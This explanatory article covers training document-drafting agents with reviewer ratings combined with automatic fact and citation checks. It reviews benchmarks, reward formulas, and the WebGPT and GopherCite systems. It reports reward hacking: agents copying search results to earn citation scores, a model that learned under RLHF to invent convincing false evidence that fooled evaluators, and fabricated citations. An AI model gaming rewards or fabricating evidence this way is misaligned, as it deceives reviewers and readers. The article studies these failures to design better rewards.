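# Combining reviewer ratings with citation checks and fact-checking rewards when training drafting agents

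## What reviewer ratings and automatic fact checks each measure in a draft

A drafting agent is a language model, usually with search tools, that writes a document for a person to review, such as a research report or a legal brief. Developers often train these agents on reviewer ratings, which are scores people give to drafts or choices they make between two drafts. A rating combines everything the reader noticed into one number or choice, and it reflects accuracy only as far as the reader knows the subject or opens the sources. Several research groups therefore add an automatic check, in which software scores the draft by comparing its claims or citations with source documents. Both scores are used to compute the reward, the number that training tries to increase.

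*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), an audit of four search engines that answer in prose with citations, includes a short answer that shows how far the two scores can diverge. The answer is about discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope. Its first sentence describes Webb as built to look into the dusty clouds where stars and planets form, and cites nothing. The second credits Webb with the first direct image of an exoplanet (a planet orbiting another star) and with a picture of the Pillars of Creation, a star-forming region, and cites a NASA page and a CNN page. The last states that Webb will study the next object to arrive from interstellar space, and cites another NASA page.

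A reader who knows little astronomy would probably rate the paragraph well because it is fluent, relevant and cites three sources. But the exoplanet claim is false, since other telescopes had photographed exoplanets years before Webb's launch. The NASA page cited for it is about Webb confirming that a planet exists, not photographing one.

### From ratings to a training signal

People cannot rate every draft that an agent produces in training, so developers fit a preference model (usually called a reward model in the literature) to predict how people would rate a new draft. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which is to train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit the preference model to them, then optimise the language model against the preference model's scores.

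*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, gives the mechanics. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, and the preference model learns a score r for every answer such that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of 2 means that about 88% of raters should prefer A. The pairs carry no record of why a rater chose as they did, so the model learns whatever tended to separate winners from losers, whether that was accuracy or layout.

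Reviewer ratings are also noisy. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and preference models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group 69.6% of the time. Ratings also depend on the instructions raters receive. OpenAI asked raters to prioritize helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

The simplest way to use the score is best-of-n selection. The agent writes n drafts, the preference model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one without changing the agent.

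Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the agent on a fixed set of pairs, each containing a chosen and a rejected draft. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that developers can do this with a simple cross-entropy loss, without reinforcement learning. The loss falls as the chosen draft becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against a frozen reference model. Either a person or a fact checker can pick the chosen draft. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) points out a drawback: the pairs predate the training, so they may resemble the agent's writing less and less as it changes.

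Online reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring new drafts throughout training. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the agent writes several drafts for one prompt, and training compares each draft's reward with the group's average. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a draft's advantage is its reward minus the group mean. Four drafts with rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.6 and advantages of +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. Training then makes the first two drafts more likely and the last two less likely.

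A preference score is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", and hard optimisation finds its flaws. The usual brake is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already included. InstructGPT's version is

training reward = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where x is the prompt, y the draft, π the agent in training and π₀ the starting model. Averaged over the agent's drafts, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, hence "KL penalty". A larger β keeps the agent closer to where it began. The penalty knows nothing about facts, though: a starting model that writes fluent falsehoods can go on writing them at no cost.

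### How the automatic check works

The check begins with claim extraction. A language model splits the draft into atomic claims, statements that each carry one checkable piece of information. The Webb paragraph yields roughly five:

- Webb can look into the clouds where stars form.
- Webb can look into the clouds where planetary systems form.
- Webb took the first direct image of an exoplanet.
- Webb photographed the Pillars of Creation.
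- Webb will study the next interstellar visitor.

A single score for a whole sentence can't separate its supported facts from its unsupported ones. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT contained both.

Next, in the retrieval step, the system looks for passages about each claim in a fixed collection or through a search engine. A language model then judges whether the passages support the claim. The simplest score is factual precision, P = S/T, where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. If the passages support every claim in the Webb paragraph except the exoplanet claim, P is 4/5, or 0.8.

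Three instruments recur in this literature, and they differ at nearly every step. FActScore, the oldest, checks biographies against Wikipedia. Min and colleagues deliberately defined support as agreement with a chosen source, not as truth in general, and weighted every fact equally. The score measures only precision, the share of stated facts that are supported, so an agent can raise it by writing less. They recommended reporting the number of facts and the refusal rate alongside it.

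They also built an automatic version, and its best variants came within two percentage points of human scoring when averaged over many biographies. Individual verdicts were less reliable. With ChatGPT as the checker, most mistakes were passing facts that Wikipedia did not support. Because a training reward scores one draft at a time, it includes errors that would cancel out across a benchmark.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces Wikipedia with Google Search. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) lists its steps for each claim: rewrite it so that it makes sense alone, check its relevance, write search queries, run them and decide. SAFE also comes with a score that penalises thin drafts:

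F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), with R = min(S/K, 1).

Whoever runs the test chooses K, the number of supported claims that counts as complete, and this choice can change the score a lot. *HalluLens* (2025) quotes results in which GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 when K is 64 and 66.4 when K is 178.

VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only claims about a specific event or state that evidence could in principle settle, whereas FActScore and SAFE extract everything, including opinions and statements like "3.2 is a number". It also reads neighbouring sentences during extraction, so it needs no rewriting step. Raters preferred its claim lists to SAFE's 93% of the time. To check a claim, VeriScore uses it as a Google query and takes up to ten results as evidence.

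Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that the tested models produced in a domain, which was 21 for one set of everyday "explain this" questions. With K = 21, the Webb paragraph has R = 4/21, about 0.19, and an F1@K of only 0.31. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) also uses VeriScore, running on GPT-5, but sets K to the median number of supported claims, so scores with the same name may not be comparable.

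VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" whether search results contradict it or are inconclusive, so the label is weak evidence that the claim is false. When human annotators checked 320 claims against search results for Song and colleagues, they found 55% supported and 2.8% contradicted. The rest were inconclusive, often because no result mentioned some part of the claim or the link between its parts. VeriScore's open-weight verifier also matches human labels imperfectly (an F1 of 0.841). Because inconclusive claims count as unsupported, a reward built on VeriScore favours statements that search snippets can confirm, such as dates and job titles, over the causal explanations and historical judgements that make up much of a good report, even when these are right.

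### Existence, support and truth

Citations raise three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the cited document exists, whether it supports the sentence, and whether the sentence is true. Looking up the document answers the first. The usual test for the second comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), which defines when a statement is "attributable to identified sources". In Liu and colleagues' version, a sentence passes if an ordinary reader would still accept it with "According to [the cited pages]" added at the start. The third depends on the world, and an automatic check can only approximate the answer from the evidence it retrieves.

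Checking whether a sentence is true can give a different result from checking whether it has a citation. Webb's opening sentence is true but uncited, while the exoplanet claim is false but cites a real NASA page. A source can also support a false claim. Min and colleagues describe an answer from Perplexity, a search-based system, which said that a film had won its maker several awards for first-time directors. Wikipedia made the same statement, citing a news article that did not support it, while a Wikipedia table listed one award. In their Perplexity sample, 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones had citations, so the presence of a citation revealed little about whether a sentence was supported.

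The two standard measures of support are citation recall and citation precision. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a source that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Liu and colleagues count a partly supporting citation towards precision only if the sentence's citations together support it fully and no single one does. Their annotators judged that in the Webb answer the first NASA page gives no support, the CNN page partial support and the last NASA page full support. One of the three sentences is fully supported and one of the three citations counts, so the paragraph scores 33% on both measures. Its factual precision is 80%.

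Across the four engines, citation recall averaged 51.5% and citation precision averaged 74.5%. Engines whose answers people found more useful tended to have lower citation precision (r = −0.96, based on only four engines). Liu and colleagues suspect that copying from web pages explains this, because copied text matches its source but often answers the question poorly.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated both measures with a model that judges whether one text entails another. They then applied best-of-n selection, generating four ChatGPT answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest citation recall. Citation recall rose from 73.6 to 84.8, while correctness, measured by how many of the expected short answers appeared in the text, went from 40.4 to 40.2. In this experiment, selecting for better-supported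 answers did not make them more correct.

In one test, returning the top search result as the answer and citing it earned almost perfect citation scores, and only a separate fluency measure exposed the problem. An agent that learned this trick in training would be reward gaming, which many papers call reward hacking. It would raise its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, or while making it worse. An agent can game ratings with polished prose, and fact checks by copying or by stating trivial facts that are unlikely to be wrong. These different weaknesses are the main argument for using both.

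### Four ways to combine the two scores

Let Q be the quality term, the part of the reward that comes from a rating or a substitute for one, and F the fact-check term. The most direct combination is a weighted sum:

R = aQ + bF.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) combines a preference score with one or more automatic checks in a weighted sum, with every weight set to 1.0. In such a sum, good prose can offset a factual error, and the weights determine by how much. If one term varies much more between drafts than the other, it decides most comparisons whatever the nominal weights are.

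A gate removes that trade by giving nothing to a draft that fails the check:

R = Q if F ≥ t, otherwise 0.

The threshold t can be as strict as "no errors at all". A stricter threshold makes it more likely that every draft in a group fails. Under GRPO, all the advantages are then zero and the group provides no training signal. Some rewards contain a gate unrelated to facts. Chen and colleagues, for instance, give −1 to any response in the wrong format.

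A router applies the check only where facts matter:

R = F if the task is factual, otherwise Q.

According to Amatya and colleagues, FLAME, a 2024 method from Lin and colleagues, ranks answers to factual instructions by factual precision and all other answers by an instruction-following score. This avoids fact-checking poems, but it also means the ranking of factual documents includes no measure of quality. Peng and colleagues also use a router, but theirs selects which checks to run and keeps the preference score in every case.

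The remaining design makes the fact check the main reward and uses the rating as a guard against lost quality:

R = F + μ · [1 if the draft beats a reference draft, otherwise 0].

Chen and colleagues also use a weighted sum, with μ set to 0.1, but their quality term has only two values. Once a draft beats the reference, further polish doesn't increase the reward.

Suppose a preference model gives the Webb paragraph 0.9 for quality, and gives 0.6 to a plainer draft that drops the exoplanet claim and has no errors. Suppose also that only the original beats the reference draft. These invented numbers lead to different winners:

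| Rule | Original (Q = 0.9, F = 0.8) | Plainer draft (Q = 0.6, F = 1.0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum, a = b = 1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Gate, t = 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Router, factual task | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Guard, μ = 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Only the weighted sum picks the draft with the false claim, and doubling b would reverse that.

In most published experiments on these designs, Q comes from a model instead of a human reviewer. This is either a preference model or a language model acting as a judge, which may score drafts against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria). Peng and colleagues use the preference model ArmoRM. Chen and colleagues use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the judge in training and GPT-4o in the final evaluation. They acknowledge that their study has no human validation, citing an estimated cost of $4 per response for human fact-checking.

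Preference models and judge models have biases, such as favoring longer drafts, and an agent can learn to satisfy those biases instead of the people the models stand in for. Switching to a different judge for the final test, as Chen and colleagues did, guards against overfitting to one model but not against biases that both models share. When such a paper reports that quality held up, it means that GPT-4o or a similar model scored the new drafts at least as high as the old ones. The experiment did not measure whether an editor or a lawyer would agree.

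## How people rate drafts when nobody checks the sources

On the public website Search Arena, people question two anonymous AI models with web search, read the answers side by side and vote for the one they prefer. The answers carry clickable citations, which voters are free to ignore. In *Search Arena* (2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues released 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from seven weeks of use in spring 2025. The users came from 136 countries. They asked for a single fact in only about a fifth of their prompts, and otherwise wanted things like analyses, summaries and recommendations, which are closer to a drafting agent's work.

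To find out what voters responded to, they fitted this formula to the votes:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …)

Here s is the overall strength of the model that wrote each answer, and each d is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length, on a common scale. This is the preference model's formula from the previous section, with part of the score written out as named features. A coefficient β of zero means the feature made no difference to votes. With β = 0.285, a one-unit lead in the feature raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 57.1% if the two answers are otherwise evenly matched.

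A language model paired claims from about 800 conversations with the pages cited for them, then labelled each page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The percentages below follow from the published coefficients.

| Feature | β | Chance of winning with a one-unit lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the answer | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 57.1% |
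| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 56.8% |
| Number of sources cited | 0.209 | 55.2% |
| Contradicting citations | not significant | – |

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Some were near misses, where the source was on a related subject or the claim differed slightly from what the page said, and a voter who skimmed the page could easily have accepted them. The result for contradicting citations is unclear. If voters had noticed these citations and minded them, the coefficient should have been clearly negative. It wasn't, but if such citations are rare, 800 conversations may be too few to show a negative effect.

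These are correlations, and voters may have been rewarding thoroughness, since answers with many citations may also be more thorough. The coefficients are on a normalised scale, so they don't give the value of one extra citation. The votes were also noisy. Three experts judged 100 of the pairs and, excluding ties, agreed with the original user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

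An experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, makes the causal reading more plausible. They showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Trust was lower among participants who checked the citations, but they chose whether to check and may have done so because they already doubted the answers.

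Readers of scientific answers sometimes seem to behave differently. *SciArena* (2025) describes a similar voting platform for questions about the scientific literature, where citation count was not a dominant influence and the length coefficient was 0.141, less than half of Search Arena's. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that in SciArena votes, an answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. But in *OmniScientist* (2025), evaluators of literature reviews consistently favoured the answers with more citations over more selective ones. How a preference model scores citations will therefore depend on who voted and what they were reading.

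### Useful answers with poor citations

The 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues covered 1,450 queries on each of four search engines. Annotators first saw each answer without its citations and rated how helpful and informative it was. They then compared its statements with the cited pages. The ratings therefore reflect only the prose.

| Engine | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) | Citation recall | Citation precision |
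| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |

YouChat earned the highest usefulness rating although its citations fully supported only about one statement in nine. Across the four engines, usefulness is negatively correlated with both citation recall (r = −0.53) and precision. However, the negative correlation with recall depends entirely on YouChat, since among the other three engines the more useful ones also had higher recall. The usefulness ratings also span only 0.28 points. The audit does show that annotators could find an answer very helpful when almost nothing in it had adequate support.

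Liu and colleagues suggested that answers with better citations tended to be less useful because engines copied from their sources, and they did not think this tradeoff was inevitable. Engines whose text stayed closer to the cited pages also had higher citation precision (r = 0.80), which fits this explanation. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat closely paraphrased two web pages about biological evolution and cited both correctly, but it did not address society. YouChat did discuss society, in a fluent paragraph with no citations.

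### Training a model to win approval

These studies look at finished models. Training raises a further problem, because a model that gains reward whenever people approve of its answer can learn to win approval for wrong answers too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human evaluators. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

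They first taught Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, to read a long passage, choose between two answers to a question and argue for its choice. They then trained it against one of two preference models. One was a general model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site like Search Arena but for ordinary chatbots, and the other was a task-specific model trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. Finally, 35 evaluators, who could read the passage, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right.

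After training, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points with the general preference model and by 6.0 with the task-specific one, while accuracy barely changed. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct, rose more, from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general model and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific one. Evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they had not become lazier.

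The model already invented evidence before this training, but often clumsily, with quotations that made no sense or were irrelevant to its answer. After the training, its invented evidence was persuasive. In one case, it defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

A programming version had a similar outcome, with false positives rising from 29.6% to 47.9%. This version is less direct evidence about ratings because it rewarded passing two simple tests, which Wen and colleagues chose to imitate how their evaluators checked code.

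The control condition matters most for reward design. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled evaluators far less often, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the misleading answers. It is less certain how far the result applies to modern drafting agents, because the model was small, the tasks had definite right answers and the time limit was tight. An evaluator with half an hour could have searched the passage for the invented quotations, but a reviewer with a forty-page report and sixty citations may have even less time for each citation.

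### Fake citations before and after post-training

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked whether the same mechanism explains why models cite papers and court cases that don't exist. A fake reference looks as good as a real one to someone who doesn't look it up, so a reward based on unchecked ratings would reinforce both. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analyses before putting any question to a model.

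The 900 questions cover US federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. Each field has 100 questions of each of these kinds:

- **Known-real:** the question concerns a well-known work or case that a capable model should remember.
- **Obscure-but-real:** the source exists, but only 2 to 49 later works or cases cite it, so a model has probably not memorised it.
- **Unanswerable:** the question concerns something that does not exist, so no correct citation is possible.

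Naboulsi put the questions to twelve checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at successive stages of training. The checkpoints came from three open-weight model families with between 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each family had a base model, trained only to predict text, and three post-trained versions: one after imitating example answers (supervised fine-tuning), one after direct preference optimisation, and the final release. The models answered from memory, without search tools. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fake, and counted answers without citations as clean.

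The clearest result came from changing only the prompt. Each model answered the question once as written and once with an added request for at least two academic citations.

| Checkpoints | Fabrication, bare question | Fabrication, citations requested | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points, and the gap was above 40 points in all three fields. To test whether asking for citations increased fabrication only by making answers longer, Naboulsi added a length-matched prompt that asked for at least three substantive paragraphs and did not mention sources. Post-trained models fabricated in about 45% of those answers, 28.4 points less than when the prompt asked for citations, so length cannot account for most of the effect. The number of citations accounts for some of it, because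 more citations mean more chances for one to be fake.

The fall among base models deserves little weight because they mostly ignored the request and cited nothing, which the scoring counts as honest. Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, including the base model Qwen2.5-72B. Its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when it received the request, much as a post-trained model's would. Across all fifteen checkpoints, the difference was 41.5 points, and the increase among post-trained models was almost unchanged.

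The percentages are approximate because they rely on databases and a language model with web search to identify fake citations. In a sample that only Naboulsi checked by hand, about a fifth of the citations the language model had labelled fake were real. The hand check also showed that 8 of 20 citations the databases had passed were fake, which led to a correction. Without that correction, the 47.8-point difference shrinks to 33.5 points and the length-matched gap to 12.6, but neither changes direction.

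### The prediction that failed

The estimated fabrication rate on obscure-but-real questions also rose during training, from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final releases. Taken alone, this increase looks like strong evidence for reward gaming.

But Naboulsi had registered a more specific prediction that the rise would be steepest on the obscure questions. A model that only lacks knowledge should handle obscure and unanswerable questions the same way, because it can't produce a real citation for either. If training had taught the model to fabricate by rewarding it, Naboulsi reasoned, the obscure questions should stand out, because a real source exists and the incentive to invent one is strongest.

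In the first test, the odds of fabrication grew 1.09 times as fast per training stage on obscure questions as on well-known ones (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21), which is consistent with no difference. That test was weak because Naboulsi ran only twelve of the 23 planned checkpoints, which left a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen checkpoints, that chance rose to 83% and the estimate fell to 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01), which points slightly the other way. Naboulsi counts the larger test as evidence against the prediction that the odds would grow faster on obscure questions.

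The timing also fits poorly with the reward-gaming account. Most of the rise in fabrication had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. Preference optimisation then added 12 to 16 points in each family to the raw rates across all prompts, so preference data may have made fabrication worse. The last stage added almost nothing.

In another experiment, Naboulsi tested whether a careless scorer would favour the post-trained models. He built a preference model that saw only surface features: how many citations an answer had, whether their format was conventional, and whether the author names and venues looked plausible. After training on one set of model families, it preferred the final release to the base model in 86% of pairs from a family it had not seen. Nearly all of that preference came from the citation count. Among pairs with equal counts, the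 figure was 51.6%, close to chance. Since the preference model learned from AI-written answers and not from people's votes, the 86% shows what a scorer that counts citations would reward. Search Arena and SciArena give conflicting evidence on whether human raters behave the same way.

Naboulsi's answer to the title question is "possibly, but not proven". The main rival explanation is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so a model that is asked for two citations and can't look any up may invent them even if fakes were never rewarded. Another result fits this explanation well: when models were told in the prompt that admitting uncertainty was better than citing a wrong source, fabrication on unanswerable questions fell from 55.0% to 13.9%, averaged over all twelve checkpoints. Separating the two explanations would require training the same model under different rewards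 and comparing the citations, as Wen and colleagues did for arguments about a passage.

### What a reward built on ratings alone would teach

The case against relying on ratings doesn't depend on how that question is settled. Suppose a developer fits a preference model to votes like Search Arena's. If the model picks up the same pattern, its score will rise almost as much for irrelevant citations as for supporting ones. An agent trained to maximize that score would have little reason to search for supporting pages, or to weaken or drop claims it can't support, because attaching a loosely related page is much easier.

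More votes would not fix this, because averaging removes disagreements between raters but not a habit that most of them share. A larger dataset only measures that habit more precisely. Replacing people with a language model that scores drafts does not help if the model doesn't open the sources either. In one later experiment, training on such a model's scores alone raised the error rate.

One remedy is to show raters the evidence, as OpenAI's WebGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite did with quotations from sources. The other is to add a fact-checking term to the reward. Based on the findings above, counting citations would make matters worse. Checking that each cited document exists would catch Naboulsi's fake references, but not Search Arena's irrelevant citations, which linked to real pages. To catch those, the check has to compare the claim with the page. The rating is still needed, because Bing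 Chat's answer about evolution would pass this check on every citation without answering the question.

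## WebGPT and GopherCite: raters who were shown the quoted evidence

OpenAI published WebGPT in December 2021, and DeepMind published GopherCite in March 2022. Both teams trained their models on people's choices between two answers, as InstructGPT's developers did. Unlike InstructGPT's raters, theirs saw each answer with passages the model had quoted from web pages, so they could check it without doing any research.

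### How WebGPT gathered its evidence

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to answer questions from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model used a text-only browser. At each step it received the question, part of the current page and a summary of its earlier actions, then issued one command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting. When the model quoted a passage, the browser checked that the words were on the page and saved them with the page's title and domain. After browsing, the model received the question and the saved passages and wrote an answer that cited them by number.

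The model first learned to use the browser by imitating about 6,000 demonstrations, in which contractors answered questions with the same tools. Contractors then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, most of them written by models.

Nakano and colleagues asked raters to judge whether each claim was supported, meaning that a reliable reference backed it or that it was common knowledge. Raters did not have to find out whether the claim was true. They read one answer and its quotations, rated the trustworthiness of the sources, marked how well each claim was supported, and then did the same for the other answer. Finally, they chose the more useful answer overall, giving most weight to whether it contained unsupported information and next to whether it answered the question.

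Training used only the rater's final choice, reduced to better, worse or equal, so an unsupported claim lowered an answer's reward only if it had affected that choice. For most of the project, the other rating steps were optional in 90% of comparisons. Nakano and colleagues tried training the preference model to predict some of the other annotations too, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

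The preference model took the question, answer and quotations as input and was trained on pairs of answers as described for InstructGPT, with ties counted as a 50% preference for each answer. Nakano and colleagues used its scores for both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time, but preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answers to the imitation model's only 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little to selection alone. Two suggested reasons are that selection lets the model try many more websites and judge them afterwards, and that reinforcement learning more easily exploits the preference model's errors.

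### What WebGPT's raters preferred

Raters preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. In a separate test, raters preferred the model's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For that test, Nakano and colleagues removed WebGPT's citations, hired new raters, gave them only brief instructions, and told them to look up doubtful claims with a search engine.

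The WebGPT team argued that references would make ratings less noisy, because it is easier to agree on whether a passage supports a claim than on whether the claim is true. But their raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, about the same as InstructGPT's contractors, who had no quotations to check. The tasks were too different for this comparison to show whether references reduce noise. Neither the WebGPT team nor the GopherCite team trained a comparison model on ratings made without the evidence, so it is unclear how much the quotations contributed.

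An outside analysis suggests that raters who were shown quotations still judged answers differently from experts. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired specialists in seven fields to compare answers and explain their choices. They analysed 50 of these explanations and 50 by WebGPT's raters. The specialists mentioned factuality 36 times and WebGPT's raters 20 times. Specialists also treated completeness as decisive twice as often (12 against 6), while WebGPT's raters put more weight on conciseness and specific detail. The two groups judged different questions, and the specialists' explanations were about three times as long, so they had room to mention more factors. Still, a rater who relies on the quotations can check only the statements they cover, and will struggle to notice what the answer left out.

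### How GopherCite guaranteed its quotations

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, a system built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. The system sent the user's question unchanged to Google Search and gave the model long extracts from the top results, so the model did not learn to browse. The model then wrote a short answer followed by a page title and a quotation from that page.

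The model wrote special markers to show where the answer, the title and the quotation began and ended. While it was writing a quotation, the software blocked every token (a word or piece of a word) that would not continue an exact passage from the supplied pages, a method called constrained sampling. Without it, the largest model copied its quotations perfectly only about 75% of the time after its initial training.

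The software for this was a prototype and let some errors through, so Menick and colleagues also added an automatic penalty during reinforcement learning. A program subtracted 2 from a response's value in any of these cases:

- It could not parse the quotation.
- The page title did not match any of the supplied documents.
- The quotation did not match the source word for word, ignoring capital letters.
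- The answer or the quotation was missing.
- The quotation was shorter than a set minimum.

This is an early example of adding an automatic check to a learned preference score. The check tested only whether the quotation was real, and people still had to decide whether it supported the answer.

### Judging "plausible" and "supported" separately

Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether it was supported. An answer was plausible if it would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in conversation. It was supported if the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. Raters could not use outside tools, and they were told to mark an answer as unsupported if they already knew it was false.

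Menick and colleagues needed raters to judge both whether an answer was plausible and whether the quoted evidence supported it, as two examples show. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside, and quoted a page containing the same statement. Raters marked this answer as supported but not plausible, since it explains nothing. Asked when the pubs ran dry in a poem, GopherCite gave an exact date but quoted lines with no date in them, and raters marked the answer as plausible but not supported.

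If only one of two answers was both plausible and supported, raters were instructed to prefer it. Otherwise they could consider helpfulness, fluency and how much they had to read. This is something like the gate described earlier, but it existed only in the instructions. The preference model learned from the raters' choices and could predict them incorrectly.

Its training data contained 33,242 pairs, of which 5,817 were constructed from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and not from ratings of model answers. Some of these gave the same answer a genuine quotation in one version and random sentences in the other, so that only the evidence could explain the preference. The preference model also learned to predict whether an answer was both supported and plausible:

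loss = ½ (error in predicting the preferred answer + error in predicting "supported and plausible").

Menick and colleagues used the preference score for best-of-n selection and for reinforcement learning. They tested the results on 121 ELI5 questions and 115 factual questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of questions people had typed into Google. The table gives the share of answers that raters found both supported and plausible.

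| Method | Google questions | ELI5 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised model, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised model, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of n | 74.8% (n = 64) | 66.9% (n = 16) |

The margins of error are six to eight points, so the ranking of the two best-of-n methods is uncertain on both sets. Human-written reference answers with their evidence scored 83.5% on the Google questions. On ELI5, raters preferred GopherCite only 42.9% of the time when comparing it with top Reddit answers that contained links. With reinforcement learning, the share of plausible ELI5 answers also fell as n grew, perhaps because having more candidates made it more likely that an error in the preference model would determine which answer was chosen.

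### Letting the model decline

GopherCite could also answer "I don't know" when the preference score fell below a threshold. With the threshold set so that it attempted 70% of questions, more than 90% of its attempted answers to the Google questions were supported and plausible, as were more than 80% on ELI5. Using the preference score to decide which questions to skip worked better than using the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

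A developer can choose the threshold after training, trading coverage for quality. The score predicts whether a rater would prefer the answer and its quotation, so it can filter out answers that would leave a rater unconvinced, but it cannot directly detect a false answer with a convincing quotation.

### Supported answers that were false

Menick and colleagues found many such answers with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as plausible and supported.

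In a separate task, raters judged the answers without the quotations, but with a list of trusted correct and incorrect answers beside them.

| Model | Supported and plausible | True | Informative | True and informative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher, without search | – | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite, best of 16 | 59.3% | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% |

TruthfulQA counts "no comment" as true but uninformative. About ten points of Gopher's 31.0% truthfulness score came from uninformative answers, which GopherCite almost never gave. The two models gave about the same share of answers that were both true and informative, so learning to quote evidence did not make the answers more truthful on these questions.

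The raters' comments suggest that they knew the claims were not literally true. Menick and colleagues partly blame their instructions and training data, which did not cover slogans or fiction. They also point out that hardly anyone publishes a page explaining that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that must quote a source has little support for the true answer. By contrast, articles do debunk the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, and GopherCite answered that question correctly. In their announcement of the system, *GopherCite* (2022), they suggest letting a future model ask whether the user wants the literal truth or what is true in the world of the advertisement.

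WebGPT did better on TruthfulQA. Its answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, ahead of every GPT-3 model that Nakano and colleagues tested. They attribute this to Bing's filtering and their instructions to prefer reliable sources. GopherCite's raters had less to judge a source by, since they saw a page's title but not its web address. However, the two systems differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of this. WebGPT still quoted unreliable pages at times, and one of its answers included the claim that a wish can come true "by the power of thought".

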